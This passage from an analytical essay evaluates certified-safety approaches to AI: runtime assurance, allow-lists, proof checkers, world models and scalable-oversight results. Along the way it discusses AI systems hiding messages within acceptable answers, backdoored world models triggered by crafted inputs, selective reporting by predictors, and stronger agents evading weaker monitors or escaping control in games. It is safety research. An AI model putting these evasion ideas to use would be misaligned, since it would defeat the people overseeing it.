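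The original design needs a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance, which is difficult for complicated machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) Their design has an advanced controller, a backup controller and a decision module, and only the decision module has to be correct. It always holds a stored sequence of commands that is safe to follow forever, with the last command repeating once the others have run out. At each step:

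1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands to it, making a sequence that is meant to end somewhere permanently safe, such as at a standstill.
3. The decision module works out where the whole sequence would lead. It simulates the sequence if the model is deterministic, and otherwise computes a set containing every state the machine could reach.
4. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the decision module keeps the old sequence.
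5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence.

Safety follows by induction. The machine starts with a permanently safe sequence of commands, and the decision module replaces it only with another permanently safe one. After the machine executes a command, the rest of the sequence is still permanently safe. The proof holds whatever the two controllers propose, so they can be neural networks, contain bugs or crash.

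A decision module that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about usefulness. The advanced controller keeps full control if each of its commands can be followed by a permanently safe sequence, the backup controller always finds such a sequence when one exists, and the decision module accepts every such sequence. A sound decision module that rejects some of these sequences still guarantees safety, but it no longer guarantees that the advanced controller keeps full control.

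In a simulation of the design, twelve robots had to cross a circle while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The decision module overrode the advanced controller ten times, every robot reached its target, and the smallest gap was 1.724 units. In a second test, groups of F-16 aircraft flew towards one another across a circle. The backup controller used neural networks that engineers had designed for encounters between two aircraft. With the new design, the decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet.

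| Aircraft | Closest approach with the neural networks alone | Closest approach with black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The case with four aircraft is the most relevant to useful work. Both versions were safe, but the neural networks alone pushed the aircraft far off course, while the new design changed their routes only as much as the separation rule required. In this case, checking against a model made the system less cautious while keeping it safe.

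The model described each aircraft with 16 variables, or 240 for the group of 15, and ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop. It included the physics of flight but not how the controllers make decisions. This is good evidence that, where the physics is well understood, a certifier can allow useful work without matching the skill of the system it checks.

The aircraft study is weaker evidence about real aircraft. The decision module simulated a single future for each sequence and did not allow for wind or faulty sensors, and in the largest test the margin above the limit was six inches. The robot study did include a check that accounted for uncertainty, and computing all the reachable positions for seven robots with 28 variables took about two milliseconds. The starting fallback for the aircraft, flying in circles forever, is permanently safe only because the model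 leaves out fuel. Mehmood and colleagues more realistically describe circling as a way to give people time to intervene.

The design also requires a safe place to stop. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but a backup controller cannot retract a published recipe for a poison or recall an organism that spreads by itself. If the harm is delayed, the decision module would have to follow each sequence for years to establish that it was permanently safe, so the model for one short step would have to predict as far ahead as a model for the whole plan.

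### Lists, unique answers and monitors

Another way to reduce the demands on the model is to list what the AI system may produce. One of the people behind the proposal about DNA synthesis machines replied to such criticism that they had never expected a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. The certifier then only has to compare a request with the list. People still need to show that the physical machine is the one the proof describes, as the critical essay pointed out.

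Lists of permitted actions suit routine work, but they exclude anything new until a board has examined it, and much of what people want from a superhuman system is new. Permitted actions can also be dangerous in combination even when each is safe alone. A hundred permitted actions give 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten, too many for any board to examine.

An approved list can include harmful items if its compilers don't know about their delayed effects. Manufacturers adopted CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, and any sensible board would have put them on the list at the time. Chemists recognised the threat to the ozone layer only in the 1970s.

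Ammann's stricter rule, under which the AI system must prove that its answer is the only correct one, limits the system's influence over events. If a question has k acceptable answers, and the system can also decline to reply, each decision carries at most

log₂(k + 1) bits.

If only one schedule is acceptable, the system can convey one bit each evening by submitting it or withholding it. Over a thousand evenings that is a thousand bits, about enough for a short sentence, so operators who worry about hidden messages would have to limit the total as well. With seven acceptable schedules, the system could convey three times as much. Requiring a unique answer also makes approval harder to get, because the system has to rule out every alternative to prove that a schedule is the cheapest, whereas a proof of safety concerns only the schedule itself. The AI system and the verifier do this extra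 work, and it does not require a more detailed world model.

The only correct answer to a question may still be harmful. If someone in 1930 had asked for the cheapest refrigerant that neither burns nor poisons people, a CFC might have been the only answer, and an honest system and a malicious one would both have given it.

Operators can also watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a backup when those signs appear. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was difficult to model, so the robot's developers represented it with three extra springs. This approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, though nobody had proved how large the error could be. A monitor could compare the real ball with the simulated one and switch to a backup controller if they diverged.

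Monitoring works if detecting the error and switching over takes less time than the harm takes to occur. If a cooling fan fails and a machine room warms by one degree a minute from 31 degrees, operators have 29 minutes before it reaches a limit of 60. They have no time if the harm is the first sign of error, as with a message that has already persuaded someone. Delayed harm may give no sign for decades. In 1935, a monitor on a refrigerator that used CFCs would have found it working as the model predicted, even though CFCs damage the ozone layer once released.

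The certificates that Dalrymple and colleagues describe hold only if the world model is right, and monitoring is a way to test that condition. In a comment on Ammann's response to critics, Hatfield-Dodds praised monitoring but said it would be entirely pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, as the name "guaranteed safe" unfortunately suggests.

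### What has been built?

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is broader. He called it "risible" to claim that sound and non-vacuous over-approximations are feasible, or that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. In his view, advocates also describe closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but say that near-future AI in general needs rigorous guarantees when they argue for the importance of the work. He acknowledged that the two arguments often come from different people.

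Taken literally, the charge is too strong. The analysis of Airbus's flight control software was sound and raised no false alarms, and a car that obeys the rule for following distances can still drive. The charge has held up much better for open domains, since nobody has produced a useful bound for conversation, persuasion or the general effects of a new organism. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. That is correct, but for a car charger an electrician can show this.

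Hatfield-Dodds also called the research vaporware and said he would love to see a demonstration project. Another participant thought this unfair because the main paper was then less than a year old and ARIA was funding projects that would serve as tests. The LessWrong critic wanted small prototypes built early and expected them to fail.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to provide such demonstrations. According to Ammann, the original thesis of early 2024 aimed to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper. The programme invited teams to work on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

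The plans then changed twice. First, the £18 million machine-learning strand was cancelled. In a November 2025 interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple said that, more likely than not, no team would have qualified for the money. By then, his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

In 2026, the programme also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications. The programme, now directed by Ammann, explains on its page that AI had advanced faster than expected, disproving the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A certified way of using AI reduces risk less if anyone can obtain a similar system without the certifier. First-round projects continued. One team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals,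 built mathematical models of supply processes and began testing applications with industrial partners. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several theory teams as finished and others as active, including an Oxford group working on formal certification of AI agents.

These changes are weak evidence against the bounding reply, because the programme did not try to certify a powerful AI system on a real grid, and so did not find the limits too loose. But they mean the most relevant experiment has not taken place. ARIA's accounts from 2026 describe models, tools and theory, but no AI system running a physical process under a certificate.

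Software is a more promising area for results. Ammann points to an earlier programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. By late 2026, Ammann's own programme was accepting proposals on a rolling basis for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams would build the software in eight-week sprints, with AI doing much of the work, and a separate group would test each system by attacking it. The programme's later ambitions still include grids, medical devices and industrial control, but it is due to end in 2027.

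## Can a weaker certifier rely on stronger AI to build and check the model?

ARIA expects AI to do much of the work of writing verified software, and defenders of certification hope AI can help build the certifier too. Capable AI would draft the world model and the safety specification and search for proofs, and people would check the results with the help of simple programs. If this worked, building a certifier might take as much capability as the parity claim says, but checking it well enough to trust it would take much less.

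### Why checking a proof is easier than finding it

Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but they could confirm within seconds that 83 × 97 is correct.

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. The checker reads the steps one at a time and needs no information about why the prover chose them. If a prover has ten possible moves at each point and the proof takes a hundred steps, the prover might have to search 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, but the checker reads only a hundred steps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. People therefore need to understand only that code, not the proof or the AI system that found it.

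Some safe policies have no short proof. A proof that nobody can beat a chess program within ten moves may have to cover hundreds of trillions of lines of play, unless someone finds a shortcut like the one for the lone king. A stronger AI is more likely to find such a shortcut if one exists, and the checker can then confirm it with little computation.

### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

Recent work in mathematics shows that a proof checker can be far less capable than the prover. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in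 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that does the checking, verified every logical step.

The agents' work also exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counted 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains the largest. A 1986 proof of a key part of the classification depended on an assertion that has counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Axiom found a new proof. The false assertion had been in the literature for forty years, but it could not be used in the Lean version because Lean accepts no assertion without a proof.

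The other project concerned Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1908, a prize for a proof attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question two months later exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed a year to close it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked version in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reported no new errors in the published mathematics. In early attempts, however, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

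Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that in a second run, 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. They had a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first version. The new proof was a seventh as long as the first.

These results are strong evidence that a checker can be far less capable than a prover. The kernel cannot find even an easy proof, and the agents' early failures did not make the final theorem less certain. The results also bear on one of the LessWrong critic's less confident objections, that nobody could prove much about a world model that took too much computation to run on many inputs. The largest of the 26 exceptional groups in the classification has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, far too many to list, and the proof covers it along with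 infinitely many other groups. But such proofs are possible because groups have an exact and regular structure, and a detailed model of a city's inhabitants would have much less of that structure.

Checking a proof also does not make it safe to run the AI that searches for it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training a specialised AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and knows little about the world outside mathematics and computer science. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem were general-purpose models with a command line and a file editor. In the second run, Anthropic kept each agent in a sandbox with no internet access. One program screened every command before it ran, and another reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Martin writes that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

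### What a proof checker takes on trust

People need to inspect very little of the Fermat proof. It assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, and its conclusion fits on one line. A separate program confirmed that this line matched the version in Lean's main mathematical library.

A certificate for a grid schedule assumes much more, because every equation and every limit in the world model is a premise of the proof. The earlier transformer example assumed that the load and the weather add between 20 and 35 degrees an hour, so the temperature never passes 70. If the builders wrongly put the upper figure at 25, it would follow just as rigorously that the temperature never passes 50. A proof checker would accept both proofs, because it cannot check the assumed figures against the real transformer.

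The comparison with the 1986 error fails here. The false assertion about groups was mathematical, so Lean could require a proof of it, but the heating limit is a claim about a particular transformer in a particular place, and someone has to measure it.

A world model that many people or AI systems wrote together may also contradict itself. Suppose one part of the grid model implies that a charger draws no power when it is switched off, and another implies that every charger draws at least 5 watts at all times. Once a schedule switches off a charger, the model implies that 0 is at least 5. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so it could be used to prove that the schedule is safe, and the checker would accept the proof. An AI system that searches hard for a proof might find the contradiction long before the builders do.

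As a simple partial defence, the builders can take the records of a real evening when some chargers were off and check whether the model allows what happened. This model doesn't, so something in it must be wrong.

### What can a weaker party test?

Tests of this kind do not require much ability, because a single observation can refute a cautious model's claims. If the model puts an upper bound of 70 degrees on a temperature and a thermometer reads 74, the model is wrong. The person reading the thermometer does not need to know why it is wrong or be able to write a better one.

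Passing such tests is weaker evidence. If a transformer stays within the model's limits on 3,000 evenings, or about eight years, we can be 95% confident that it exceeds them on fewer than one evening in 1,000, provided the evenings are independent and future ones resemble them. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 8,200 years. Testing small parts is much faster. Forty thousand car chargers provide three million charger-evenings in 75 days, which is enough to show the same one-in-a-million limit for each charger. This again assumes that their faults are independent, which would not be true of a fault in software they all share.

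The AI system can also change the conditions that held when people collected the data. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and start driving more aggressively around them, so a good safety record from the early years no longer applies.

Tests against data are weakest if the AI that wrote the world model designed it to give wrong answers. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an AI model can contain a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. If the world model were a neural network from an untrusted source, it could match every past record and still give a false answer when a schedule contained a certain unusual pattern. The AI system proposing the schedule could then include that pattern.

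This is a good reason to want a world model that people can read. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write it as a program, which may be fairly readable if they learned to program from human code. They also suggest favouring theories that AI can translate into ordinary language and back with little change. Experts could then compare each part with what they know. For a learned system that generates many candidate models, they could check whether it gives reasonable weight to the models scientists already use. If it gives almost no weight to the standard equation for heat flow, something has probably gone wrong. But these comparisons help only where scientists already have a model, and they may have none for the parts that matter most for a superhuman plan.

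Reading a world model also takes time. An expert who could carefully check 100 lines an hour would need 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, to check a million lines. A program checks the 43 million lines of the classification proof, so nobody needs to read them, but no program can do the same for the premises of a world model. Keeping the model small therefore helps a great deal, even if it makes the model less precise.

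People could also have one AI write the world model and reward a rival AI for each error it finds that people can confirm. For the schedule that cracks a turbine shaft, the rival might point out that the load rises and falls at the shaft's natural frequency. An engineer who would never have thought of this can look up the frequency and test a similar shaft. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar for specifications, in which AI generates cases that satisfy one candidate specification but violate another. It might produce a schedule that stays within a limit on voltage but exceeds a limit on how fast the load can change, and engineers would decide whether the schedule should be allowed.

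Khan and colleagues tested a related idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. This is encouraging, but the judges lacked only the text, which they could have understood if they had read it. A person judging a dispute about unfamiliar chemistry may also lack the knowledge needed to understand the subject.

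A rival's objection is most useful if people can check it quickly. If a rival claims that a new refrigerant will damage the atmosphere in forty years, checking the claim may require long experiments. People could refuse every plan a rival objects to, but then the rival could block anything. Rivals may also miss the same effect because they learned from the same data, or have their own reasons not to report it.

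The LessWrong critic argued more generally that anyone who doubts that people can safely use vast amounts of AI labour for safety research should have correspondingly less faith in a plan that depends on it. A commenter on Ammann's reply to critics thought that most of the proposals would need AI so good that the plan would no longer matter. That objection is overstated for proofs, which AI already produces. It is more serious for world models, because the people checking them may not be able to tell good work from bad.

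### Accepting parity and removing the goals

If people cannot check a stronger AI's world model, they might try to build one they have other reasons to trust. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would be very capable but would not pursue goals. One part generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty, so the answer to a question about a possible event is a probability.

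The Scientist AI, like the guardrail in Bengio's earlier work on bounding harm, would block an agent's proposed action if its risk exceeded what people accept. Dalrymple and colleagues rate a successful world model of this type at level 2 on their scale, or level 4 if it passes further checks.

Bengio and colleagues largely accept the parity claim. Their paper describes a guardrail that can work out the consequences of whatever a superhuman agent proposes, and Bengio told the *Guardian* in June 2025 that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He thinks the guardrail need not be as dangerous as the agent, because the danger comes from combining superhuman ability with goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can model agents, such as people, without being one. They would also keep the system's training objective independent of its effects on the world, so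 that it gains nothing by influencing events, and might restrict it to questions about hypothetical situations.

The LessWrong critic agreed that such a system would be extremely valuable. He thought that if developers had an equally smart copy of their AI with no goals of its own, they could use it to monitor the original, and scheming (an AI's secret pursuit of its own aims) would no longer be a substantial threat. On this view, the formal certifier is hardly needed, because people could ask the trusted copy whether a plan would hurt anyone.

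But the critic doubted that developers could keep the two kinds of system separate. Reasoning well about the world involves deciding what to think about next, which lines of thought to drop and when to look for more evidence. He compared this with human reasoning and guessed that a good predictor would have to be an agent in the same sense. Skalse thought a predictor was unlikely to develop hidden aims unless developers trained it on tasks that require an agent, or trained it to model something that might itself be scheming, such as a human. He agreed that a guarantee would still require something more, such as being able to read the model.

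Human behaviour is a large part of what a guardrail against a superhuman agent would have to predict, so Skalse's exception may cover the most important case. A system trained to model schemers will not necessarily scheme itself, but nobody yet knows how to rule this out for a system that people cannot interpret.

A further problem, raised by the LessWrong user Raymond D, is that several internally consistent world models may fit all the data but give conflicting answers to questions that people cannot check. A superintelligent predictor could choose among them, and people might be unable to tell. For example, two models might agree about every drug tested so far but disagree about whether a new one is safe. The predictor could report only the model in which the drug is safe without contradicting any evidence.

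Keeping every model that fits and judging the drug by the one that predicts the worst outcome would remove this choice. But people would then have to know that the list of models is complete, and they would be relying on the same predictor to write it.

### How well do weaker overseers judge stronger systems?

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight depends on the difference in capability between an overseer and the system it oversees. They treated oversight as a contest in which the system tries to get past the overseer, and had language models of different strengths play four games. They measured general capability by Elo rating, the chess scale on which a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9% of the available points.

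Engels and colleagues then used the results to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. The table shows their estimates of how often nested oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | What the stronger system tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
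|---|---|---|
| Debate | Win an argument for a wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Stay hidden among the other players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape control in a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the gap grows. They would be far too low for any system that could do serious harm. They also weaken the case for trusting a very capable AI by building up to it through a chain of weaker ones. Even if each of five links had a 90% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold only 59% of the time.

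Later studies of monitoring are somewhat more encouraging. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2025), Kale and colleagues had language models look for covert misbehavior by agents, such as passing on private information. With a better procedure for reviewing an agent's record, weaker models could reliably monitor stronger agents. But monitors became much less reliable when the agents knew they were being monitored. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that giving a weak monitor more computation improved its monitoring of a strong agent, especially if the monitor could read the agent's written reasoning.

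In all these studies, the overseer has to judge whether something is wrong, and a clever opponent can mislead it. A proof checker makes no such judgement, and no argument can make it accept an invalid step. The overseer in Backdoor Code has to find the flaw, but a certifier can refuse any program that arrives without a proof. The model that Engels and colleagues use allows for this difference, because skill at a task stops improving once a player has mastered it, and a stronger opponent then has no further advantage. Proof checking is such a task, because a small program already does it perfectly.

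Judging whether a world model leaves something out is much more like Backdoor Code. The person or AI judging it is looking for something a more capable system may have omitted, perhaps on purpose. They cannot reject every model without a proof of completeness, because no model of the real world has one.
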